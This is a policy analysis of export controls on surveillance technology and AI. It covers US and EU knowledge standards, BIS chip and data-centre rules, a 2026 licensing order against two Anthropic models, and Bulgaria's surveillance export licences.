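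A bribery case shows how a prosecutor can build an argument from circumstances. The defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, that privatisations there were especially prone to it, and that the press had reported on his partner's past conduct. He also put shell companies between himself and the partner. If repression were a forbidden use, a prosecutor could argue in much the same way against a software seller who knew that a police force jailed protesters, had read that a reseller worked for it, and sold through that reseller anyway.

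BIS may treat what one employee knows as known to the whole firm, even if its managers are unaware of it. If a firm investigates a red flag and can't explain it, BIS advises dropping the sale or applying for a licence.

The EU rule uses the word "aware", which the Council of the European Union interprets as positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A theoretical risk isn't enough unless it rests on the facts of the particular sale, but the exporter must look for those facts.

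Suppose a company sells an unlisted program that combines phone-location, travel and payment records to secretly profile a named person. The buyer, a consultancy in a country whose police arrest opposition activists, says it investigates insurance fraud. The table shows how the two standards apply to different evidence, assuming both laws forbid use in repression.

| What the seller has learned | American standard | EU standard |
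|---|---|---|
| The police have a bad record, and the program could help them | Not met | Not met |
| The consultancy is four months old, shares an address with the security service, wants alerts on 300 named people, and won't say why | Probably met | Probably not met |
| The same facts, and a manager has told the sales staff to stop asking questions | Met, since the manager is avoiding the answer | Unclear, though the company has failed to do its checks |
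| An engineer at the consultancy writes that the security service will use the program to find protest organisers | Met | Met |

An American official could argue that the address, the list of names and the silence show that the security service is the likely user. A European exporter with the same evidence could reply that it suspects this but doesn't know it. A European court might be less willing to accept that reply than the guidelines suggest, especially if the exporter had stopped asking questions.

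An American exporter who knows of a forbidden use needs a licence at once, while a European one has to notify its national authority and wait for a decision.

The assumption behind the table overstates US controls, because the United States has no catch-all for repression. Its knowledge standard applies only to weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and a few other uses. An American company could have the engineer's message in its files and still sell the program without a licence, unless the buyer was on the Entity List or some other rule applied. The EU's catch-all does cover repression, although its test of knowledge is less demanding than the American one.

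### Article 5 step by step

The procedure for an unlisted surveillance product runs roughly as follows:

1. The exporter checks whether the product meets the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, using the listed items as a guide to the technical features that matter.
2. It asks whether somebody could misuse the product, alone or as part of a larger system. Red flags include reports that others have misused a similar item, or that someone has used it for unlawful surveillance of an EU citizen.
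3. It looks at the buyer, any resellers and the human rights situation in the destination, and reviews what the buyer has stated about its plans. Red flags include an obvious relationship with a government that has a record of repression, and past exports of surveillance tools to abusive countries.
4. If these checks make the exporter aware that the item is for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war, it notifies the national authority.
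5. The authority decides whether to require a licence. It can also act without a notification, by telling the exporter that the item is or may be for such a use.
6. An authority that requires a licence informs its customs service. It also tells the other member states and the European Commission, unless it considers the transaction too sensitive. The other states have 30 working days to review the case, and any of them can ask for up to 30 more.
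7. If every member state agrees that essentially identical sales should need a licence, the Commission publishes the item in the EU's Official Journal, with the destinations where appropriate. Publication then becomes a red flag for other exporters.

The words "may be" in the fifth step let an authority act on a possibility, while an exporter has to report only what it knows. This division makes sense because the authority may have intelligence reports that the company will never see. But it means most difficult cases reach an official only if the exporter is more cautious than the law requires or the official hears of the sale some other way.

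Exporters also have to decide what counts as repression. The guidelines take the term's meaning from the EU's rules on arms exports, where it includes torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A violation can be serious because it is widespread or systematic, or because it is severe for the people affected. A finding by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe helps to establish that a violation is serious, but it isn't essential.

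SIPRI objects that the arms rules were written for military equipment and contain no guidance on judging how a buyer has used surveillance tools. A police force that has never fired on a crowd may look fairly safe to a rifle exporter, even if it reads activists' messages. SIPRI suggests adding surveillance risks to the official guide to the arms rules.

It is hard to say how often authorities have used the procedure. The Commission's annual reports must cover applications and decisions on cyber-surveillance items, but there seems to be no public count of notifications under Article 5, or of the licences that authorities required because of it. The best available evidence is SIPRI's qualitative judgement in October 2024 that use had been limited. A low count would be hard to interpret, since an exporter who drops a suspicious sale has nothing to notify. The regulation provided for the Commission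 to evaluate Article 5 after September 2024, and a useful evaluation would at least include the figures.

In *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS counted 149 businesses that applied in 2003 for licences they needed under the older weapons rules only because of what they knew about the use or the user. The count is old, but it shows that some companies do come forward when the only reason for a licence is information in their own files.

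### Weapons catch-alls and AI training

In May 2025, on the day it announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI rule, BIS extended the old weapons catch-alls to the training of AI models. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that advanced chips for training could help weapons programmes and military intelligence in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Three activities might need a licence:

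- sending advanced chips to any cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies with headquarters in those places
- putting chips that a cloud provider already owns to that use
- giving support or services, as an American person or company, that may assist such training.

The statement requires knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but its description of each activity mentions only knowledge that the training is for a company from one of those places. A cloud provider may well know that its customer is a Shanghai start-up without knowing who will use the finished model.

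WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the BIS guidance itself gives exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. That seems too strong on a literal reading of the standard, because BIS said only that access to chips has the "potential" to enable these uses, and a potential use can be quite improbable. But a company that tested the point would take a large risk. BIS also said that it might put foreign firms on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes the warning in the guidance as especially relevant to foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

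The control on support matters most for AI because it doesn't depend on an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 BIS had held that selling computing power over the internet was outside its rules. An American engineer who helps a foreign weapons laboratory train a model on rented computers may send nothing abroad but is still giving support.

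Since then BIS has relied less on what customers intend. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China but attached conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants had to, among other things, confirm that the chips wouldn't go to weapons or military-intelligence users, describe how the buyer would check its own customers, and list the planned remote users in certain countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its chip controls also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

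BIS's rule on data centres with customers from China and other embargoed countries took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of chip power), or about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across several buildings. Data centres that were already selling this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.

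BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries. The rule still uses the word "knowledge", but the supplier now has to know a headquarters address and a quantity of computing, which it can check, rather than somebody's plans for a model. This is probably much easier to enforce, but it is no longer really a control on intended use, because the customer's purpose matters only under the exemption for commercial recommendation systems.

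The weapons and military-intelligence rules still apply below the threshold. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a cluster of 200 chips will be used to design nerve agents. But suppose the same 200 chips, in a data centre in Malaysia, will be used to train a face recognition model that picks out Uyghurs for a Chinese police bureau. That cluster is too small for the November rule, and police work is neither a weapons programme nor, usually, military intelligence. The supplier might still need a licence because Malaysia is one of the five destinations that BIS singled out in November for extra chip licences. In most other countries it might not need one, even if the police had described the project in writing.

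### What sellers of police technology knew

A control based on knowledge is useful only if sellers tend to know something about the intended use. The 2025 Associated Press investigation into American technology in Chinese policing is good evidence on whether they do, because its reporters had leaked emails and internal documents as well as advertisements.

Some sellers were open about intended use. Until August 2025, Thermo Fisher, which makes laboratory equipment, advertised DNA kits to the Chinese police on its website as suited to the country's population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop in China as having "all-race recognition". Other sales material used official phrases such as "stability maintenance", which in practice often means preventing protest.

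IBM's agents in China sold i2, a program for analysing police intelligence, to the police in Xinjiang. One agent, Landasoft, later copied the software for a system that flagged people there as potential terrorists. IBM said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014 and had prohibited sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015.

An advertisement aimed at the police proves that the seller wanted police customers, but not that it knew what a particular police station would do with a particular kit. A sale to the Xinjiang police after 2017, when reports of mass detention were spreading, would probably still meet the American standard, because a seller who followed the news could hardly have thought misuse unlikely. It might not meet the EU standard, because the Council treats such marketing as a red flag and not as awareness in itself.

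The investigation concentrated on companies with something to expose, so it can't show how typical they were. These companies also had little reason to be careful, because the export rules did not penalize them for knowing about repression. Under a catch-all, the advertisements would probably have disappeared first, and candid emails soon afterwards. Sellers would still have known much the same things, but investigators would have had more trouble proving it.

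The Landasoft episode points to a different limit. A catch-all control depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale, but software already in the country can be copied without another export. The same would be true of model weights.

### Knowledge as a basis for control

The best argument for catch-alls is that officials don't have to describe the technology in advance. SIPRI reports that Switzerland proposed adding phone-location tools to the Wassenaar list, and that political divisions within the group made agreement unlikely. Under Article 5, a national authority can require a licence for the next sale of such tools without asking Wassenaar's other 41 members. Germany and Spain have put data-retention systems on their national lists, but the catch-all can apply to these systems across the EU.

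Unlike a test of design purpose, a catch-all can also cover the sale of an unmodified AI model to an interior ministry that writes its own instructions for it. Article 5 probably doesn't cover such a sale, because its definition of cyber-surveillance items leaves out general-purpose models. An exporter could therefore know exactly what the ministry planned and have no duty to report it. Drafters who want to control these sales should write a rule that applies to any item, as the weapons rules do, but only for a short list of coercive uses.

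The main objection to a rule based on knowledge is that it rewards sellers for knowing less about their customers. BIS forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding information, but a seller who sees no red flags can take the customer's word. This works fairly well for industrial lasers, where a salesperson talks to the buyer and an engineer installs the machine. Most of the general red flags come from that kind of trade, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a bakery ordering lasers. Someone who buys access to an AI model with a credit card needs no shipping or installation, so red flags about those can't appear. As of January 2026, none of the 29 red flags in the BIS guidance mentioned police or human rights.

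The incentive to avoid learning how customers use a product may be worse for AI than for machinery. A developer that hosts its model and reviews suspicious accounts may learn of a forbidden use, while one that hands over the weights probably won't. If liability depends on knowledge alone, the more careful company carries more legal risk, and its lawyers may well advise it to look less closely.

Regulators could respond by imposing a duty to investigate. BIS proposed something close to one in 2004. The proposal would have treated an exporter as knowing about a forbidden use if a "reasonable person" in its position would have concluded that the use was more likely than not. In return, a company could have gained protection from penalties by reporting its red flags and how it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days.

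Industry disliked the proposal. Most of the commenters who discussed the new definition thought BIS was changing the law while claiming to clarify it, according to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2006). Several predicted that few firms would use the protection, and some thought applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the proposal after receiving 18 comments. The complaint about the protection was reasonable, but it was an objection to the paperwork and didn't show that companies should be free to ignore what a reasonable person would notice.

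Under the 2004 text, BIS would have expected an inquiry that was "reasonable for a party in your circumstances", so a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment would have had to ask more than a distributor of standard goods. This standard would suit AI well. A company that connects a model to a ministry's case files would have to find out what the files are for. A developer with a million subscribers could concentrate its inquiries on government customers and unusually heavy users.

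Scaling the duty would also help small firms, but only partly. BIS estimated that up to 106 of the 149 applicants in 2003 might be small businesses. A company with twelve employees can ask for a written statement of use, check a company register and read the local news, but it can't find out who is behind a consultancy in a foreign capital. Under a "high probability" test, it may lose legitimate sales because it can't rule out a dishonest explanation.

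Differences between national rules make this harder. EU law lets each member state go beyond Article 5 and require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspecting misuse. The sale to the four-month-old consultancy could therefore need a licence in one EU country but not in a neighbouring one. When one state imposes a requirement, the others have to review the case, but they don't have to reach the same conclusion. A vendor with offices in both countries could choose to sign the contract in the one that doesn't require a licence.

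A government notice avoids several of these problems. It doesn't depend on what the seller has learned or can afford to find out, and a small firm that receives one no longer has to guess. But officials must hear about a sale before it happens, and nobody applies for permission to export an unlisted product. Notices are therefore practical for controlling a few products from a few well-known developers, but not for monitoring thousands of software companies. BIS sent one by letter to the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

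## The 2026 US order against two general-purpose AI models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government stopped both with an is-informed letter.

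### From the order to its withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He told the company to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, so the order covered many people inside the United States, including some Anthropic staff. The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and that hostile military intelligence services could use the models' hacking abilities.

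Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was complying but called the order a misunderstanding.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily from then on. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This is understandable, because officials could see the names of everyone who would get Mythos 5, while anyone could open an account to use Fable 5.

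Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported method of bypassing the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reported that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

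### Two legal powers

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

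Neither provision clearly supports a ban on every foreigner for every purpose. The first concerns one kind of user in a few countries. The second is broader, but Congress requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify an emerging technology. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

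Officials normally use is-informed letters much more narrowly. Commerce has often used them to require sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment to get licences for deals with particular customers in China, and has followed many of them with public rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

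The risk of diversion could justify the order's breadth. An intelligence officer from a hostile state could open an account through a front company in France, so a worldwide requirement makes some sense if nobody can tell which accounts are fronts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that, given the models' reported abilities, the risk from foreign military intelligence has a factual basis. But Lutnick didn't explain how that risk justified cutting off a Canadian programmer or one of Anthropic's researchers in San Francisco.

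### What Lutnick left undefined

The order applied to "the Mythos or Fable models", but it is unclear what that means for a product that runs on the company's own servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things a control on an AI model might cover.

| What is controlled | Who needs a licence | Fit with the existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle the file | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
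| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because such an answer may contain technology for a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because BIS has treated remote use as a service |

Lutnick's wording seems to cover all three. A control on the weights alone would not have affected public access, but it could have barred some of the researchers best placed to fix the safeguards.

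Technology falls under the EAR only if it is needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick didn't say what that was. He also didn't describe the military-intelligence use he had in mind, or tell Anthropic what it would have to change for the controls to end. The order defined the controlled technology only by naming the models. Names are easy to apply, but these covered nothing that a rival sold and probably wouldn't have covered Anthropic's next model.

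### Whether using a model is an export

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in Boston counts as an export to India. If the engineer has since become a citizen or permanent resident of a third country, it counts as an export to that country instead. Most of the legal argument about the June order concerns whether answering a user's question is a "release".

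Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to think it isn't. In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one either, because it doesn't reveal the technology. People who use Fable 5 see its answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An American company can therefore give a foreign employee in the United States a complete working copy of an ordinary program without making a deemed export. It would be strange if the same employee caused one by sending a question to a program on somebody else's server.

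BIS had also given the cloud industry three pieces of formal advice, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

- In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of whatever its customers make with it.
- In 2011 it advised that such a company doesn't need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can reach customers' controlled data.
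- In 2014 it advised that there is no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

The 2014 advice is the closest to Fable 5. These opinions answered questions about specific facts, so they don't bind BIS for every kind of service. Still, they were on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter, and many companies had built their businesses on them.

Distillation gives the government a way around all this. A customer can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, gaining much of the first model's ability without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. In September 2026, three US agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). China's commerce ministry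 had flatly rejected an earlier accusation in July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat object code as source code. The comparison is good but imperfect, because reverse engineering takes skilled labour, while a few hundred automated accounts can put millions of questions to a model. Even so, distillation is an argument for controlling bulk use by rival laboratories, but it has little to do with someone in Toronto who asks twenty questions a day. In September, the agencies themselves responded by recommending defences that companies could adopt.

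Treating each answer as an export would avoid most of the difficulty. If a foreign user asked for and received working code to break into a phone, the answer might count as technology for developing intrusion software, which is already on the control list. Regulators would not have to decide whether the user had "accessed" the model. A regulator concerned with coercion might prefer this theory because it depends on what the model does. But it works best for answers that contain controlled technical information. No entry on the control list covers a ranked list of activists to arrest, which contains only names.

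### The Remote Access Security Act

When Lutnick acted, Congress was already considering a bill to settle the question, the *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the new version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

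On a literal reading, that would include a foreign student in Chicago who uses a server in Virginia. It would also include access that a provider allows through negligence. This is a stricter standard than the "high probability" test for knowledge, though the bill doesn't lower the standard for criminal liability. BIS would still have to write rules on which items and users need licences.

Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed. Its House sponsor, Mike Lawler, has said that present controls don't apply to remote access, and the Senate sponsor, Dave McCormick, has said that BIS cannot require a licence for it. Their statements deserve some weight, but one chamber's vote on a bill doesn't decide what an existing statute means, and the sponsors were mostly thinking of Chinese companies renting American chips.

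The Senate version matters more for coercive technology because, according to Latham & Watkins, its definition includes remote access for training AI models capable of surveillance that would undermine human rights. That could cover a foreign police bureau that trains a face recognition model on a small cluster abroad, which the weapons rules probably miss. It would not obviously cover a police officer who uses a finished model to sort informers' reports, because that isn't training.

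The bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in March and still pending on 25 June, when the lobbying group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law since.

### The Chinese answer

China's draft technology catalogue of October 2026 takes the opposite approach to the same question. A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (*商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口*, 2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as such a transfer, but use through an app, a website, a subscription service or a direct connection between programs doesn't. Companies that install such a model on their own cloud servers abroad could get automatic licences, because the ministry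 considers the risk easier to control.

The ministry also exempts lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This seems inconsistent with its test, since a model on a phone in Brazil has left China. Perhaps officials think a small version no longer contains the technology they want to keep in China.

China's rule is much easier for companies to follow, and it suits Chinese companies that want foreign customers. AsiaOne reported that the authorities had discussed earlier in the year whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, so the exclusion was probably deliberate. But the rule does not close the gap for coercive uses, because a foreign secret police force could send its files to a restricted Chinese model every day without anyone needing an export licence.

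### The case for the order and the case against

A letter takes effect on arrival, whereas BIS took more than eight years to bring the intrusion software controls into force. If officials believed that a hostile service might soon use the models, waiting for public comments would have been hard to defend. The abilities were also real. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and had withheld it from the public for that reason.

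According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the letter was a last resort, sent after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Officials then negotiated, exempted the least risky users after two weeks and lifted the order after eighteen days, a short time for an emergency measure. They also obtained a better filter and a promise of earlier access to future models.

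Anthropic disputes this account, saying that it received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Anthropic later ran its own tests and found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do everything that had alarmed officials. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already asked the government to lift the order.

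The government didn't publish its evidence or any standard, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The House members asked whether officials had tested other developers' models in the same way, and whether Anthropic was given a chance to fix the problem first. Such a chance would be close to a hearing, which the law on is-informed letters doesn't seem to guarantee.

There was also reason to suspect retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliatory, but the government had no good way to show otherwise because it issued the order in a secret letter to one company, with no criteria.

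The order also cut off access for countries that had done nothing to prompt it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber defences suffered as a result. An Indian official, S. Krishnan, objected that "we can't have abrupt cut-offs", according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Foreign buyers now have a reason to prefer models they can download, including Chinese ones, because the US government can't cut off access to them.

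The factual dispute rests on a choice between two tests, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Officials could control only models that give an adversary a new ability, or they could control any model that has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test. The second is easier to apply, so Hoefer thinks officials may drift towards it, although it could cover nearly every advanced model. The first would never cover coercive technology such as face recognition, because police forces can already buy it from many suppliers.

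### What followed

Legion LegalTech, an American maker of software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company had been building Fable 5 into its product and employs developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that the models' output counts as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week later. The court seems not to have ruled on these arguments, and might well consider the case moot.

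The government took a softer approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, apparently without requiring a licence. On 26 June OpenAI initially released the models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown. Anthropic made similar promises about testing and wanted them to lead to regulation that applies equally to every developer.

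As of early December 2026, BIS doesn't seem to have published such a process, or any criteria for sending another letter like the one in June. There is also no public sign of a second order against a model. That is weak evidence that none was issued, since is-informed letters are confidential and the June letter became public only because its effects were impossible to hide.

The November rule on data centres from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't require anyone to get a licence to use a model. The same document formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI rule, which had created the only American list entry for the weights of general AI models. The next official who wants to control a model will therefore have to use a letter again or write a new entry. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it in its holding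 category, 0Y521, so that every developer could check its own models against them.

### A control on users that shut down the product

Catch-all controls rest on the assumption that a seller can refuse one customer and keep serving the rest, as a maker of industrial pumps can. Anthropic could not do this because its public model had users all over the world, it had no record of their nationalities, and the order took effect immediately. A rule about foreign users therefore led to a shutdown for everyone, including US customers, under a legal provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

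Lutnick had restricted who could use Fable 5, but the negotiators ended the dispute by changing the product. The public regained access once a filter stopped the model from doing one particular thing. Officials could have begun by requiring a licence only for versions without an adequate filter. Anthropic would still have had to withdraw the model for a while, but it would have known what to fix, and its foreign engineers could have helped.

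Filters would be harder to use against most coercive functions. A filter can look for requests to write attack code, though it also stops some honest programmers. But sorting witness statements for a fair trial and sorting them to find dissidents may involve the same request, so a filter would stop both or neither. For those uses, the provider has to know something about the customer, which again raises the problem Anthropic could not solve in June, although a company could check a few hundred police and security customers far more easily than the whole public.

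The order also did not address coercion, because it controlled two products and not the work done with them. The export rules would still have allowed an interior ministry that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June to continue sorting its files that evening with one of Anthropic's older models.

A letter aimed at that ministry would need different terms. It could name the ministry and its contractors, or a class of security bodies in stated countries, and list the functions they may not use a model for. It could also require the developer to refuse them remote access. That requirement would have a firmer legal basis if BIS relied on its power over American "support" for named bodies instead of treating each of the model's answers as an export. If the letter had a fixed expiry date, officials would have to justify the restriction in a public rule or let it lapse.

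## Enforcing the control after classification

Classifying a product correctly only settles whether its seller needs a licence. An official can still approve a sale to a secret police force. After any approval, someone has to find out what the buyer does with the product.

### What Bulgaria licensed

Circles, a company in Bulgaria, makes systems that locate phones and intercept calls, largely by exploiting weaknesses in the international telephone network. In 2014 it joined the same corporate group as NSO, the Israeli maker of Pegasus.

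Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) draws on 2018 to 2023 records from the government commission in Sofia that approves or refuses export licences. Each licence was valid for a year. Human Rights Watch checked the files' metadata and matched the export codes in the files with codes the economy ministry had released under a freedom of information request. The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* and Insurance Journal (2026) name some of the buyers.

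| Buyer | What the licence covered | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence agency, United Arab Emirates | Voice interception system, $10,000 | 2018 |
| Foreign intelligence service, Azerbaijan | Servers and storage, over $42,000; separately, a phone-tracking system | 2022 to 2023 |
| Interior ministry, Serbia | Portable device for phone surveillance and tracking, $18,254 | 2023 |
| Domestic intelligence agency, Morocco | System for intercepting voice calls | September 2023 |
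| Military intelligence, Malaysia | Voice interception system with installation and training, over $52,000 | Not given |

The other destinations were Bahrain, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Ghana, Guatemala, Israel, Jordan, Mexico and Panama.

A licence permits a sale but doesn't prove that one took place. Press reports describe these deals as sales, but Human Rights Watch doesn't know whether Circles shipped anything, and the company didn't answer its letters. The evidence of abuse is also indirect, because it mostly concerns what these governments did with similar tools, such as Azerbaijan's likely surveillance of journalists and activists.

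Bulgaria's economy minister replied that the country does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments. The foreign ministry told Politico that, according to Circles' paperwork, the products were for fighting crime and terrorism and for search and rescue. That may well be an accurate account of the paperwork, but an official who relies on the stated purpose will approve nearly every application, because any police force can truthfully name a lawful use for a phone tracker, such as finding a lost hiker.

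EU law requires slightly more than that. Under the EU's rules on arms exports, governments must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. The dual-use regulation requires them only to take those rules into account. The regulation was supposed to tighten licensing decisions and has applied since September 2021, before the Serbian and Moroccan licences were granted. Sophie in 't Veld, who led a European Parliament inquiry into spyware, told Insurance Journal that the rules have "the status of a beer coaster". The European Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing.

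Outsiders could find out about these licences only through leaks and information requests. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) blames the Commission's January 2024 guidelines, which tell member states to report the types of product they licensed separately from the destinations. A reader can therefore learn that interception systems left the EU and that something went to Azerbaijan, but not whether the interception systems went to Azerbaijan. The Commission argues that so few companies export such products that a combined table could identify them, or help a vendor in one country win business that another country had refused. The second worry is reasonable, but publishing the figures a year late would largely address it. The Commission was due to start evaluating the regulation in September 2026, and The Next Web expects a proposal by early 2027.

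As with Predator, the wording of the controls was not the obstacle. Bulgarian officials might have decided differently if the law had required them to refuse, by default, police and intelligence buyers with a record of spying on critics, and to explain any exception in writing.

### Checks after delivery

American officials can visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might have reached Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure:

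1. A specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky deliveries and proposes a check.
2. BIS notifies the foreign government or company and arranges a visit.
3. An officer goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence of how the buyer uses them.
4. The specialist recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified, and a supervisor decides.
5. After a bad rating, the specialist puts the buyer on an internal watch list. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

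The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Officials made only 54 of them before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, or roughly 560 for every pre-shipment check. The 1,786 later checks amount to about one for every 17 applications, but some concerned goods that needed no licence, so the rate for licensed sales was lower.

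BIS officers at embassies and consulates did 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each a year. By July 2026 the number of enforcement officials abroad had risen to 25. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the head of BIS, Kessler (2026), asked Congress for enough money to post 65 and said enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

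The ratio looks far worse for China and Hong Kong, where BIS made 174 checks in the 2024 fiscal year for nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. BIS objected to this kind of comparison in the Russia audit, saying that most exports are outside its jurisdiction or carry little risk, and added that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks had ended in a bad rating. The objection is fair, but so many bad ratings suggest that more checks would find more violations.

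BIS also failed to finish some of the checks it had chosen to make. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 of 642 checks in China and Hong Kong over five years were still open, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned this from the auditors. The Russia audit found that BIS had left 15 of 94 unverified buyers off its watch list and had taken 706 days to add another.

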